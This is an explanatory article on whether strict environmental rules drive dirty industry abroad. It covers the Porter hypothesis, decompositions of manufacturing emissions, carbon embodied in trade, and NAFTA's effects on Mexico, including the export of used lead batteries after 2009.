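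On this view, a well-designed rule draws managers' attention to such waste and makes them measure it. It also assures them that money spent on cleaner methods will be worthwhile, and pushes them to find new ones. Because the rule covers everyone, rivals cannot gain by delaying the expense. The resulting inventions may save more than the rule costs. Porter and van der Linde relied mostly on case studies, and accepted that the savings would not always exceed the cost, especially at first.

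Karen Palmer, Wallace Oates and Paul Portney replied in the same year that a firm that maximizes profit would not need a government to make it do something profitable. Porter had already rejected what he called "the Panglossian belief that firms always make optimal choices". But even if managers miss profitable opportunities, regulators would still have to write rules that lead firms to them.

The copper smelters that replaced old furnaces to meet sulfur rules illustrate the disagreement over whether a rule can make a company richer. Suppose a new furnace costs $10 million a year and saves $6 million in fuel. Nobody would dispute that the rule then costs the company $4 million a year. If the furnace saves $12 million, the rule makes the company $2 million a year richer, but that leaves unexplained why the company had not already bought the furnace.

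Economists have since proposed several explanations, which Ambec and colleagues review. A manager may keep postponing a profitable project because the trouble comes before the reward. Managers may exaggerate the cost of new technology to get bigger budgets. Each firm may wait for a rival to pay for research that it can copy, so all of them do too little until a rule makes them act. These models show that a rule can pay for itself, but not how often this happens.

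A strict rule can also raise profits without prompting the innovation Porter described. If a government gives existing polluters free emission permits but makes newcomers buy theirs, it keeps competitors out and prices up, which benefits the existing firms' owners.

### Which version of the Porter hypothesis survives

In 1997 Adam Jaffe and Karen Palmer split the Porter hypothesis into versions that economists could test separately. The weak version is only that environmental rules lead to innovation. The narrow version is that flexible rules, such as an emissions tax, do this better than orders to install particular equipment. The strong version is that the gains from innovation often exceed the cost of the rule.

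The weak version of the Porter hypothesis has the best support, though the evidence is less uniform than its reputation suggests. *Empirical evaluation of the Porter hypothesis* (Lah and Kotnik, 2025) reviewed 84 highly cited papers from 2016 to 2022 and found that researchers confirmed the weak version more often than the other two and rejected it far less often. The count gives every paper equal weight, and papers with striking results may be overrepresented if they attract more citations.

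Meta-analyses have reached different conclusions about whether environmental regulation increases innovation. *Revisiting the Porter hypothesis* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues) combined 58 papers and found that regulation generally increased green innovation, and that flexible rules could foster it. But *Investigating environmental regulation effects on technological innovation* (Sun and Zhu, 2023) combined 1,276 estimates from 49 studies and found almost no effect on technological innovation.

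Both could be right if companies respond to rules by moving engineers from other projects to cleaner ones. Green patents would then rise while the total number of patents hardly changed. This would still help the environment, but a company that gave up a better product to design a better filter would have a loss that its patent count does not show.

The most direct test of the strong version is whether plants under strict rules produce more or less from the same resources. Greenstone, List and Syverson (2012), in *The Effects of Environmental Regulation on the Competitiveness of U.S. Manufacturing*, studied nearly 1.2 million yearly records from American plants between 1972 and 1993. They measured total factor productivity, which is output for a given amount of labor, capital and materials. A scrubber or a compliance officer adds to a plant's capital or labor but not to its output, so measured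 productivity falls unless the rule also leads the plant to work more efficiently.

Greenstone and colleagues found that productivity fell by 2.6 percent at surviving polluting plants in nonattainment counties, or by 4.8 percent after they corrected for two things that hide part of the loss. First, their data recorded revenue rather than physical output, and prices may rise when rules raise costs. If a plant makes 5 percent fewer goods but charges 2 percent more for each, its revenue falls by only about 3 percent. Second, the plants that the rules hurt most may have closed and dropped out of the data.

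This amounts to about $21 billion a year in 2010 dollars, or 8.8 percent of manufacturing profits. That figure covers only the effect of stricter air rules in some counties, yet it is not far below the $24.7 billion, in 2005 dollars, that plants reported spending in 1994 to run all their air, water and waste controls. The two figures measure different things, but the comparison suggests that the survey of plants' spending misses much of what rules cost.

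The one exception was rules on carbon monoxide, which appeared to raise productivity, especially at refineries. Porter's supporters can also point out that his hypothesis is about rules that leave firms free to find their own methods, while American regulators in this period generally told plants which equipment to install. The study is therefore strong evidence against the idea that strict rules usually pay for themselves, but it does not test a carbon tax or tradable permits.

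*The Impact of Environmental Regulation on Firm and Country Competitiveness* (Cohen and Tubb, 2018) combines more than 2,000 estimates from 103 publications. The most common result was no statistically significant effect, but positive effects were more likely in studies of states, regions or countries than in studies of plants, firms or industries. Cohen and Tubb think this fits the strong version of the Porter hypothesis, in which flexible rules make a country more competitive over time.

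An industry's average productivity may also rise because weak firms close. Suppose an industry has two plants of equal size, one making 120 units per worker and the other 80, so the average is 100. A rule cuts productivity by 5 percent at both, to 114 and 76, and the weaker plant shuts. The industry's average has risen from 100 to 114, although neither plant has improved, and customers of the closed plant may now buy from abroad.

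Lu and Pless (2026), in *Greening to grow*, found that environmental regulation in China raised productivity partly because some firms left the market and production shifted to others, and partly because the remaining firms upgraded. Firms in cleaner industries upgraded broadly and expanded, while those in dirtier industries bought better equipment and used their inputs more efficiently but did not grow.

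Taxes may do better than other policies, at least in rich countries. Mansouri and Tounsi (2026) found in *Market-based environmental regulation and competitiveness* that environmental taxes raised productivity and research spending in developed economies but did little in developing ones. Piekkola and Rahko found some support for the strong version among Finnish firms in *The effects of environmental innovations on labor productivity*, with a delay before productivity rose. Such a delay would help explain why studies of short periods find mostly costs.

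The weak version holds up, at least as a claim that rules steer invention towards cleaner technology. The narrow version is plausible but poorly supported. The strong version fails as a general rule. *The impacts of environmental regulations on competitiveness*, a review of the field, concludes that the gains from clean innovation do not appear to cover the costs to regulated firms. Individual firms can still gain. David Popp has pointed out that a few inventions save a great deal and most save little, so Porter's case studies could describe real successes even though the average firm loses.

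### When a strict state does lose industry

A company will move if the saving from laxer rules exceeds what it loses by leaving. The table compares the two for three imaginary plants, in dollars per $100 of sales. The scrap-metal smelter has lower moving costs because refined metal is cheap to ship for its value. Ederington and colleagues list recycled metals other than iron and steel among the goods with the lowest transport costs.

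| | Paper mill in good condition | Worn-out paper mill | Worn-out scrap-metal smelter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saving from laxer rules | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Extra shipping | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Loss of nearby suppliers and skilled workers | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Yearly cost of replacing a plant that still works | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| **Gain from moving** | **−11** | **−1** | **1** |

Only the smelter moves. If the government tightened its rules so that the saving from moving rose from 3 to 5, the worn-out mill would move too, but the mill in good condition would stay for years. A government that tracked only closures would conclude that its rules had done little harm, and might not notice the loss until the next generation of mills opened elsewhere.

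Strict rules are most likely to drive firms away when their goods are dirty to make but cheap to ship, and when their plants are due for replacement. The risk is higher if a nearby region has similar workers and suppliers, or if owners expect the gap in rules to last. Abrupt rules can also close an old plant whose owner has no better place to move it. A state can reduce that danger by announcing its rules early enough for owners to meet them when they would be rebuilding anyway, but the air stays dirtier in the meantime.

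## Emissions accounts of cleaner production and dirty imports

If strict rules drove dirty plants away, a country with cleaner air should now make fewer dirty goods, whereas it should make much the same goods with less pollution if the plants stayed and adapted. Emissions records from the United States, Canada and Europe mostly suggest that the plants adapted. But foreign factories now release more pollution than they used to in making goods for rich countries. Both findings can be true, because rich countries buy from places with dirtier methods and some rich countries import more than they export.

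### Splitting a change in emissions

The split into scale, composition and technique effects starts from a formula for a country's total emissions:

P = V × Σ θz

Here P is total emissions, V is total output, θ is an industry's share of that output, z is its emissions per unit of output, and Σ means adding up over all industries. If V′, θ′ and z′ are the values in a later year, the change in emissions is

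(V′ − V) Σ θz + V′ Σ (θ′ − θ)z + V′ Σ θ′(z′ − z)

The three terms are the three effects, in that order.

Suppose a country makes 50 units of a dirty good, releasing 4 tonnes of pollution per unit, and 50 units of a clean good, releasing 1 tonne per unit. Years later it still makes 50 units of the dirty good but releases only 1.5 tonnes per unit, and it makes 100 units of the clean good, releasing 0.5 tonnes per unit. Its total output has risen from 100 to 150 units, while its emissions have fallen from 250 to 125 tonnes.

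| | Dirty good | Clean good | Total emissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 50 × 4 | 50 × 1 | 250 |
| After scale: more output, same mix and methods | 75 × 4 | 75 × 1 | 375 |
| After composition: new mix, old methods | 50 × 4 | 100 × 1 | 300 |
| After technique: new mix and new methods | 50 × 1.5 | 100 × 0.5 | 125 |

Growth alone would have raised emissions to 375 tonnes, 250 more than the country emits. Cleaner methods account for 175 tonnes of the difference, or 70 percent, and the shift to the clean good accounts for the other 75.

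The split depends on the order of the steps. If the methods change before the mix does, 75 units of each good release 150 tonnes, so technique accounts for 225 of the 250 tonnes, or 90 percent. The order matters because the dirty good's emissions per unit fell most while its share of output shrank, and the part of the drop that comes from both changes together can be assigned to either effect.

A technique effect is more encouraging than a composition effect because other countries can copy a cleaner method. If rich countries had cleaned up by moving their smelters to poorer countries, the poorest countries could not do the same.

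### Cleaner methods in American factories

*Technology, International Trade, and Pollution from U.S. Manufacturing* (Levinson 2007) attributes most of the decline in American factory pollution to changing technology. In the version published in 2009, technology accounted for 60 to 95 percent of the cleanup from 1987 to 2001, depending on the pollutant. Growth in net imports of dirty goods could explain at most about half of the remainder, and therefore no more than about a fifth of the cleanup for any pollutant.

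Levinson (2010), in *Offshoring Pollution*, showed that between 1972 and 2001 the mix of goods that Americans imported also shifted towards cleaner industries, and shifted further than the mix they produced. If the United States had been sending its dirty industries abroad and buying back their products, the opposite should have happened.

In these early calculations, economists had emission rates for only one year, usually 1987, so they could not measure changes in technique. Instead, they estimated how growth and the changing mix of industries would have affected emissions at those rates, and attributed the rest of the change to technique. Levinson (2014), in *A Direct Estimate of the Technique Effect*, measured the change in technique directly, using emission rates for more than 400 industries in six years.

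Between 1990 and 2008, American manufacturing output rose by 35 percent after inflation, while emissions of six common air pollutants fell by 52 to 69 percent. Sulfur dioxide fell from 3.5 million tons to 1.2 million. At fixed emission rates it would have risen by 23 percent, so the changing mix of industries explains only about 12 percent of the cleanup. Measured directly, cleaner methods explain 92 percent using the 1990 mix of industries and 96 percent using the 2008 mix. (The shares add up to more than 100 because of the overlap.)

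Across the six pollutants, the share from technique ranged from 90 to 102 percent. It exceeded 100 percent for volatile organic compounds, the vapors given off by solvents and similar chemicals, because American industry had shifted toward products such as semiconductors that release a lot of them. The industries that cleaned up fastest also tended to grow as a share of manufacturing, perhaps because growing industries have more new plants, which face the strictest rules.

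Price changes could have distorted these figures. Copper and petrochemical prices tripled over the period, so without a correction, smelters would seem to have grown and to have become much cleaner per dollar of sales. Levinson adjusted each industry's sales for changes in that industry's prices. Most of the emissions figures are estimates that state agencies make by multiplying fuel use or a similar quantity by a standard factor. Errors in these estimates would change the conclusion only if they were larger or smaller in the industries that grew most than in others.

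Shapiro and Walker (2015), in *Why is Pollution from U.S. Manufacturing Declining?*, found that changes in emissions within individual products drove the decline, and built a model to explain those changes. According to GlobalSpec's *Why Air Pollution from U.S. Manufacturing Declined During 1990-2008*, they found that environmental regulation became nearly twice as strict over the period and accounted for most of the decline, ahead of productivity and trade. Shapiro and Walker measure strictness as an implicit tax, which they infer from firms' behavior using the model, so part of it could reflect something else that made firms cleaner.

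### Offshoring that looks like technique

A factory can move its dirtiest step abroad and keep the rest at home. For example, a plant that smelts ore and rolls the metal into sheet might shut its furnace and import raw metal. It would still sell sheet metal, but its emissions per dollar would drop sharply. An emissions account that still counts the plant in the same industry would record this as a technique effect, although the smelting has moved abroad. Levinson accepts that shifts within an industry can look like cleaner methods.

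Li and Zhou (2014), in *Offshoring Production or Offshoring Pollution?*, matched companies' imports with the toxic emissions of their American plants. Goods from low-wage countries were more pollution-intensive than other imports, and companies that bought more from those countries released less at home and spent less on pollution control. A company whose share of imports from low-wage countries was ten percentage points higher had about 5.8 percent lower toxic emissions at its American plants.

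Companies that import more may also differ in other ways, such as having newer plants. But even if imports caused the whole difference, they could not explain most of the national cleanup. At that rate, a 60 percent drop in emissions would require the import share to rise by about 150 percentage points, which is impossible. The comparison is rough because toxic releases are not the same as the six air pollutants. It suggests that companies do offshore some dirty steps, which Levinson's accounts miss, but that the effect is modest.

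### Greenhouse gases without a federal rule

The United States regulated local air pollution early but set no federal limit on manufacturers' greenhouse gases between 1990 and 2016. Brunel and Levinson (2021), in *Globalization and Greenhouse Gas Emissions*, therefore tested whether the United States had itself become a pollution haven for industries from countries with climate policies.

Manufacturing output grew by 26.7 percent over the period, while greenhouse gas emissions fell by 12.3 percent. If each industry's emission rate had stayed the same, emissions would have risen by 26.2 percent, so the changing mix of industries explains about 1 percent of the gap between output growth and the change in emissions. Sulfur dioxide emissions fell by 83 percent. Companies met the sulfur rules partly with scrubbers and low-sulfur coal, which do not reduce carbon dioxide emissions, and scrubbers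 use energy.

For traded goods, Brunel and Levinson calculated how many tonnes American factories would emit to make them and their parts and materials. The table compares growth in value with growth in these emissions from 1990 to 2016.

| | Value | Emissions at fixed American rates |
|---|---|---|
| US manufacturing | +27% | +26% |
| US exports | +126% | +79% |
| US imports | +229% | +254% |
| US imports from low-income countries | +858% | +378% |

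When emissions per dollar of trade fall, the mix of traded goods has become cleaner. Emissions per dollar of U.S. exports fell by about a fifth, though they should have risen if the United States had become a pollution haven. Emissions per dollar of imports as a whole rose by 7 or 8 percent. Together, these changes could fit a modest drift of dirty production out of the country, but not to low-income countries, because emissions per dollar of imports from them fell by about half.

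The result depends partly on the prices used to adjust for inflation. With 1998 prices instead of 2011 prices, manufacturing output grew by only 1.8 percent and its mix shifted towards goods that release more greenhouse gases. Emissions fell anyway, so technique still explains the whole decline. Brunel and Levinson also warn that the absence of a haven may only mean that other countries' climate policies were too weak to move any production.

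### Other countries, and the exception of India

Brunel and Levinson report similar findings on local air pollution for the European Union and Canada, where cleaner methods accounted for most of the reduction and trade for little of it. Copeland and colleagues broke down the change in emissions between 1995 and 2009 for about 40 countries, and found that in almost every one, changes in production methods mattered more than changes in the mix of industries. China's economy grew about fivefold, but its carbon dioxide and nitrogen oxide emissions grew by much less. Its changing mix of industries raised carbon dioxide emissions and lowered nitrogen oxides, so whether a shift in industry mix raises or lowers emissions can depend on the pollutant.

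India may be an exception. Copeland and colleagues cite work by Barrows and Ollivier, who found that composition and technique mattered about equally there. Broad industry categories can hide a large role for composition, but studies of rich countries that separate hundreds of industries, or more than a thousand products, still tend to find that technique dominates. The American pattern is a weaker guide to developing countries, where Copeland and colleagues consider the research on trade's role in rising emissions limited and inconclusive.

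### Counting pollution where people buy the goods

Governments usually report the emissions released inside their borders. Under this production-based accounting, a country that closes its steelworks and imports steel instead looks cleaner. Consumption-based accounting assigns emissions to the country whose residents buy the final goods:

consumption emissions = production emissions − emissions embodied in exports + emissions embodied in imports

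According to *CO2 embodied in trade*, economists developed this approach in response to worries about leakage under the Kyoto Protocol.

A car's embodied emissions include those of the car plant, the steelworks that supplied it, the steelworks' own suppliers, and so on. Economists add these up with a method that Wassily Leontief pioneered, using input-output tables, which show how much each industry buys from every other. If each dollar's worth of car takes 24 cents' worth of steel, a $20,000 car needs $4,800 of steel. Steelworks use steel too, so if each dollar's worth of steel takes 20 cents' worth to make, the $4,800 of steel takes another $960, which takes another $192, and so on. The total is $4,800 / (1 − 0.2) = $6,000 of steel.

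If car plants release 0.05 kilograms of carbon dioxide per dollar of output and steelworks release 1.5, the car's embodied emissions are 1,000 kilograms from the car plant and 9,000 from the steelworks, or 10 tonnes in all. The same sum for a whole economy is

x = Cx + y, so x = (I − C)⁻¹y

where y lists the final goods that people buy, C lists what each industry needs from every other per dollar of output, x is the total output required, and I is the matrix equivalent of the number 1. Multiplying each industry's output in x by its emissions per dollar gives the embodied emissions. Tables that link many countries can trace a car's steel to one country and its rubber to another, and apply each country's own emission rates.

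An industry's suppliers often emit more than the industry itself. Wholesalers directly release 25 tonnes of carbon dioxide per million dollars of output, but Copeland and colleagues count 201 tonnes when they include emissions from producing what wholesalers buy, such as electricity.

### How much pollution is in trade

Copeland and colleagues estimate that making traded goods, counting the whole supply chain, produced 22 to 35 percent of the world's emissions from 1995 to 2009. In 2009 the share was 29 percent for carbon dioxide and 27 percent for nitrogen oxides.

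Rich countries imported more of these emissions than they exported, and the gap grew. Their net imports of carbon dioxide rose from about 0.5 billion tonnes in 1995, or 2.5 percent of world emissions, to 1.5 billion tonnes in 2008, or just over 5.5 percent. Net imports of other pollutants also rose, to between 4 and 10 percent of world emissions for most of them. Glen Peters and colleagues estimated in 2011 that rich countries' net imports of carbon dioxide grew by 1.2 billion tonnes between 1990 and 2008, more than the Kyoto Protocol's target cuts.

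Rich countries' net imports of emissions rose by about 1 billion tonnes between 1995 and 2009, but only the part of that increase caused by climate policy counts as carbon leakage. Over the same period, emissions from China and other low- and middle-income countries rose by about 6 billion tonnes. Even if exports to rich countries were responsible for the full 1 billion, they would explain only about a sixth of that growth.

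Darwili and Schröder (2025), in *Which countries have offshored carbon dioxide emissions in net terms?*, cite research showing that the net transfer of emissions from poorer countries to OECD members peaked in 2006 and then fell slightly. A narrower gap in technology helps to explain this change. According to *The narrowing gap in developed and developing country emission intensities*, the difference in emissions per unit of output between rich and developing countries has shrunk, which reduces the extra carbon that trade causes.

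The Global Carbon Project, a network of climate scientists, publishes production emissions, consumption emissions and the transfers between countries, for example in its *Data supplement to the Global Carbon Budget 2025*. Production and consumption accounts assign emissions to countries differently but give the same world total. *Global Carbon Budget 2026* puts global fossil fuel and cement emissions in 2025 at about 38 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, up 1.2 percent from 2024, with a fall of about 0.4 percent likely in 2026.

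### Why rich countries import more pollution without losing dirty industry

Net imports of pollution can rise even if no dirty industry moves. Suppose a rich country and a poor one each sell the other $100 million of steel a year. The rich country's steelworks release 1.5 kilograms of carbon dioxide per dollar of steel, and the poor country's release 3. Making the rich country's exports then releases 150,000 tonnes, and making its imports releases 300,000, so its net imports of emissions are 150,000 tonnes even though trade is balanced. If trade in both directions doubles, net imports double.

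Levinson (2023), in *Are Developed Countries Outsourcing Pollution?*, finds that rich countries' imports have shifted towards cleaner industries. But poor countries produce similar goods less cleanly, so even balanced trade causes more pollution there than in rich countries, and growth in trade has widened the gap. Levinson considers it debatable whether this counts as outsourcing pollution.

A trade deficit adds to the effect. Suppose the rich country now buys $150 million of steel while still selling $100 million. Its imports embody 450,000 tonnes of emissions, and its net imports of emissions are 300,000 tonnes. Making the imported steel at home would have released 225,000 tonnes, 75,000 more than making its exports releases. So the deficit accounts for 75,000 of the 300,000 tonnes, and dirtier production abroad accounts for the other 225,000.

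Darwili and Schröder applied this idea to 45 countries between 1995 and 2018. They compared the emissions each country released in making its exports with those it would have released if it had made its imports by its own methods. A country that avoided more emissions by importing than it released in making exports was offshoring emissions on net. The United States and Britain, which have large service industries and trade deficits, were doing so. China was taking on emissions for other countries, though the amount was small relative to its own emissions and close to zero in both 1995 and 2018.

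Trade reduced India's own carbon dioxide emissions in every year of the study, because making its imports at home would have released more than making its exports did. India tends to export services and import manufactured goods and raw materials. On the usual measure, it still looks like a pollution haven, exporting more embodied carbon dioxide than it imports, mainly because its production methods are dirtier than those of its trading partners.

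The pollution haven hypothesis predicts that rich countries will offshore emissions to poor ones. Darwili and Schröder found no reliable link between income and net offshoring in 2007 or 2018, and in 1995 richer countries were slightly more likely to take emissions on. Counting net offshoring also made little difference to national trends, and emissions in several rich countries still fell as their economies grew.

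These estimates assume that a country could produce its imports with its existing methods, which is sometimes unrealistic. Japan mines almost no fuel, and its tiny energy mining industry has very high emissions per dollar, so its results depend heavily on how much fuel it imports. Trade imbalances also affect the comparison, whereas the pollution haven hypothesis is about balanced trade, so the study does not test the hypothesis directly.

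### What neither account can explain

A large technique effect does not show that regulation worked. Plants may have switched from coal to cheaper gas, used less fuel because they became more efficient, or lost business to cleaner rivals in the same industry. Copeland and colleagues found that American plants that were 10 percent more productive released about 10 percent less nitrogen oxide per dollar of output. If trade closes the least productive plants, the industry's emissions per dollar fall even if the remaining plants don't change their methods. Copeland and colleagues doubt that environmental policy directly caused the large technique effects for carbon dioxide, because plants have no affordable way to filter the gas out of their exhaust.

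A small composition effect does not show that trade had little influence, because plentiful capital and strict rules may push the mix of industries in opposite directions. Composition can also change for reasons unrelated to trade or regulation. Brunel and Levinson point to evidence that American households now buy a less polluting mix of goods, which would shrink dirty industries' share of production even without imports.

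Embodied emissions don't show causation either. Without trade, countries would make many of the imported goods themselves, so the 29 percent of carbon dioxide in traded goods in 2009 is not the amount that trade added. Darwili and Schröder's estimates suggest that most countries would emit more without trade, but they assume that people would buy the same goods made by the same methods. Trade can make people richer, so that they buy more, and it can change how factories work. This may be why their result differs from the meta-analysis that found trade raises carbon dioxide emissions.

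These accounts can also miss a real pollution haven effect. Suppose a country imports $10 million of steel and $10 million of electronics. Twenty years later it imports $15 million of steel and $60 million of electronics, and stricter rules at home caused $2 million of the increase in steel. Steel's share of these imports has fallen from 50 to 20 percent, so a decomposition would show imports becoming cleaner, even though the rules moved some steelmaking abroad. Levinson and Taylor attributed to abatement costs a rise in net imports equal to about 0.6 percent of the average American industry's shipments, which is small enough to be missed in this way.

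## Mexico before and after NAFTA

NAFTA comes close to a direct test of the pollution haven hypothesis. On January 1, 1994, trade barriers began to fall between the United States and Canada, which had strict environmental rules, and Mexico, a poorer country that enforced its rules weakly. Supporters and critics had both predicted the result.

### What people expected

Much of the argument was about the maquiladoras, factories mostly near the American border that import parts duty-free, assemble them and export the finished goods. Mexico had allowed them since 1965. Many of the towns around them were badly polluted. In Matamoros, across the river from Texas, neighborhood leaders took journalists and politicians on a "toxic tour", according to Multinational Monitor's *Nafta and the Environment* (1993). Richard Gephardt, the majority leader of the House of Representatives, took the tour in 1991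 while the three governments were negotiating.

Critics expected NAFTA to spread these conditions. They thought American companies would move to Mexico to escape environmental rules, taking jobs with them, and that the United States would then weaken its own rules to keep the remaining companies.

The Clinton administration called NAFTA the "greenest" trade agreement ever, as the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace recalled a decade later. Some supporters went further. According to *The Environment* (1992), published by the libertarian magazine *Reason*, the agreement might reduce pollution in Mexico and even push some of its dirtiest industries north, where they would have to be more careful. The magazine based this on a study by the Princeton economists Gene Grossman and Alan Krueger.

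### Grossman and Krueger's study

In a study circulated in 1991 and published in 1993, Grossman and Krueger compared air pollution across countries and found that it rose with income in poor countries and fell with income in richer ones. The World Bank put the turning point at $3,000 to $5,000 per person. Gallagher (2004) points out in *Economic Integration and the Environment in Mexico* that Mexico had reached $5,000 in the early 1980s. On this view, further growth should have made the country cleaner.

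Grossman and Krueger tested whether weak environmental rules were already drawing dirty production to Mexico. Using 1987 data, they checked whether the United States imported more from Mexico in industries where American firms spent more on pollution control. It did, but the difference was small and could have been due to chance. Tariffs and the costs of labor and other inputs mattered far more.

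Later tests gave similar results. Gunnar Eskeland and Ann Harrison found that American industries with higher pollution control costs invested slightly more in Mexico and three other countries, but this too could have been chance. Gallagher compared American pollution control costs with the growth of Mexican production and exports, and in some of his comparisons higher costs went with slower growth, the opposite of what the pollution haven hypothesis predicts.

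Such results are less puzzling because, as Levinson and Taylor showed, comparisons between industries can hide the effect of environmental rules. When they followed each industry over time, they found a small effect on imports from Mexico. Grossman and Krueger probably missed a real effect that was too small to make their forecast badly wrong.

### Dirty industry after 1994

Gallagher calculated how much of each country's manufacturing came from its dirtiest industries, such as cement, paper and metals.

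| Dirty industries' share of manufacturing (%) | 1988 | 1994 | 1998 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mexico, production | 30.1 | 23.1 | 26.5 |
| Mexico, jobs | 7.9 | 6.3 | 5.9 |
| United States, production | 17.0 | 15.1 | 14.7 |
| United States, jobs | 11.3 | 11.2 | 11.2 |

Dirty industry's share fell in both the United States and Mexico over the whole decade. If dirty industry had moved from the United States to Mexico, its share should have risen in Mexico, and Gallagher concludes that Mexico was not a pollution haven for American firms. Foreign investment in Mexico nearly tripled between 1985 and 1999, but electronics and transport equipment received the most.

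The four years after NAFTA fit that conclusion less well. Between 1994 and 1998 the dirty share of production rose by 3.4 percentage points in Mexico and fell by 0.4 points in the United States, as the critics had predicted. American manufacturing was more than ten times the size of Mexico's, so even a shift that small could raise Mexico's share by several points. But Mexico's severe economic crisis in 1995 may have hurt clean industries more, and the dirty share of Mexican jobs kept falling. The table rules out a mass migration of dirty industry, but a modest one remains possible.

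The table also starts in 1988, three years after Mexico began cutting tariffs, so it may miss some of the effects of opening the economy.

Dirty industries' share of American manufacturing jobs barely changed, so whatever NAFTA did to factory employment as a whole, polluting industries did not lose proportionally more jobs than others. The figures therefore give little support to the idea that strict environmental rules caused Americans to lose their jobs.

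### Cleaner American plants

Cherniwchan (2017), in *Trade liberalization and the environment*, estimated how NAFTA's tariff cuts changed emissions of sulfur dioxide and fine particulates from individual American plants. By this estimate, the cuts accounted on average for nearly two-thirds of the fall in American manufacturing's emissions of these pollutants between 1994 and 1998.

This is a surprisingly large share. Shapiro and Walker, who studied a longer period, found that regulation explained most of the decline in American factory pollution and trade explained little. NAFTA may have mattered more in its first few years than over two decades, but the two results are hard to reconcile fully.

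Freer trade can reduce an American plant's emissions in two ways. A plant that sells more to Mexico may be able to afford better equipment, which cuts its pollution without increasing pollution elsewhere. Or it may start buying from Mexico the parts that pollute most to make, as Li and Zhou found some companies did with imports from low-wage countries. The second explanation would fit the rise in Mexico's dirty share after 1994, so cleaner American plants are not in themselves evidence against a pollution haven.

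The critics who feared that NAFTA would weaken American environmental law were partly right. Cherniwchan and Najjar (2025), in *Free Trade and the Formation of Environmental Policy*, found that NAFTA's cuts in American tariffs reduced support in Congress for environmental legislation. Republican members turned against such legislation as their constituents' views changed, and Democrats who had backed NAFTA lost votes in the affected districts. This is not clearly a race to the bottom, because some residents had changed their minds about the rules.

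### The batteries that went to Mexico

The best evidence of a pollution haven in Mexico comes from 15 years after NAFTA, and the cause was a change in American rules. Almost all American car batteries end up at recycling plants, which melt down the lead for new batteries. The process can release lead dust, which harms the brains of young children, and no level of exposure is known to be safe. In January 2009 the EPA cut the amount of lead allowed in the air from 1.5 to 0.15 micrograms per cubic meter, while Mexico's limit stayed at 1.5.

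*North-South Displacement Effects of Environmental Regulation*, by Tanaka, Teshima and Verhoogen, traces the effects of the new limit on both sides of the border. In the United States, the limit cut airborne lead by 44 percent near plants where the air had been above it. Exports of used batteries to Mexico were roughly flat from 2005 to 2008, began to rise within months of the new limit, and quadrupled between January 2009 and the end of 2014.

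Mexican recyclers' value added grew by 243 percent between 2008 and 2013, compared with 62 percent in the previous five years. Value added in other Mexican metal industries shrank slightly between 2008 and 2013, so a general boom cannot explain the recyclers' growth.

To measure the effect on health, Tanaka and colleagues compared babies whose mothers lived within two miles of a Mexican recycling plant with babies whose mothers lived two to four miles away. After 2009, the share of babies weighing less than 2.5 kilograms rose by 2 percentage points more near the plants than farther away, from a base of 9.5 percent. In hospitals run by the Ministry of Health, which mostly serve poorer families, the relative increase was 4.8 points, from a base of 12.8 percent. There was no clear effect in other hospitals.

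Mothers near the plants might have had smaller babies for some other reason, but there was no sign of this before 2009. The comparison also accounts for changes at each hospital in each year. A more serious weakness is that Mexico did not regularly measure airborne lead outside its capital, so Tanaka and colleagues could not show directly that the air near the plants got worse.

In a preliminary draft titled *Toxic Recycling*, Litzow, Cecato and colleagues (2023) found that test scores at schools within two miles of the plants fell by 0.05 to 0.09 standard deviations after 2009, compared with schools farther away. The drop was slightly larger at schools downwind, which suggests that pollution caused it rather than some other change in the neighborhood. They estimated the lost future earnings at $16 million to $39 million a year, probably more than it would cost to control the pollution.

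In the 1994 model of a rich North and a poor South, the South gains from taking on dirty industry only if its government counts all the harm it causes. The battery trade suggests that Mexico's government did not. If the costs to children's health and learning exceed the price of cleaner equipment, a government that counted those costs would require the equipment.

### Why this trade moved when most did not

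Industries with high pollution control costs rarely handle goods that are easy to ship, but battery recycling did. Trucks can take old batteries to Mexico and bring the lead back.

Mexico also already had recycling plants, including one that Johnson Controls, a large American auto-parts company, had opened in 2004. When the American limit changed, companies could send the same batteries to a different plant without moving a factory, as American companies with several sites had done when the Clean Air Act tightened.

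American exporters of hazardous waste had few legal destinations other than Mexico. The United States has not ratified the Basel Convention, the main treaty on trade in such waste, and had its own export agreements only with Canada and Mexico.

The new limit may not have been very expensive to meet. One estimate put the cost at $9.6 million a year across 14 American plants. The industry produced about a million tonnes of lead a year, so the limit added roughly $10 a tonne, when lead sold for around $2,000 a tonne. If the estimate is right, many batteries must already have been close to going to Mexico for other reasons, such as cheaper labor. But the estimate may be too low, since older plants can be expensive to refit.

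The savings from recycling in Mexico were much larger than $10 a tonne. *Lead Battery Recycling and the Ecologically Unequal Exchange of a Crescive Contaminant* (Rice 2026) quotes a filing by Clarios, the former battery business of Johnson Controls, which reported that in 2020 its Mexican plants recycled batteries for 70 percent less per ton than it paid outside contractors on average. That gap includes differences in wages and the contractors' profits, so it does not measure the savings from weaker pollution rules.

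Even this industry did not leave altogether. American production of lead from old batteries fell by only 13 percent between 2007 and 2014, and 10 of the 15 plants running in 2007 were still open. Johnson Controls opened a new plant in South Carolina in 2012, after the stricter limit took effect. The plant closed in 2021, though the company denied that environmental rules were the reason.

The export trade continued. According to OK International's *Improved Lead Battery Recycling*, Clarios shipped 68 percent of the used batteries that the United States sent to Mexico in 2021. OK International, which campaigns against lead pollution, found that lead in the soil outside Clarios's plant in García, near Monterrey, averaged more than ten times the Mexican standard. Some of that lead may have built up before 2009.

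### Growth without enforcement

Mexico's environment got worse, as the critics had predicted. According to government figures that Gallagher cites, urban air pollution rose by 97 percent between 1985 and 1999, municipal waste by 108 percent and water pollution by 29 percent. The government estimated that environmental damage cost about 10 percent of national income a year.

Economic growth explains only part of this. The economy grew by about 43 percent over the period, so air pollution grew more than twice as fast. The shift towards cleaner industries should have slowed the growth in pollution. Many of the worst problems arose outside the factories, because people moved to the border towns for work faster than the towns could build sewage plants and roads. Even factories with low emissions could add to pollution by attracting thousands of workers to a place without sewers.

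The forecast that rising incomes would clean up Mexico did not come true in this period either. Gallagher found that emissions of sulfur oxides rose faster as income grew. This does not refute Grossman and Krueger's finding, because they studied concentrations in the air, which can fall while total emissions rise. But it shows that passing $5,000 per person was not enough to reduce emissions in Mexico.

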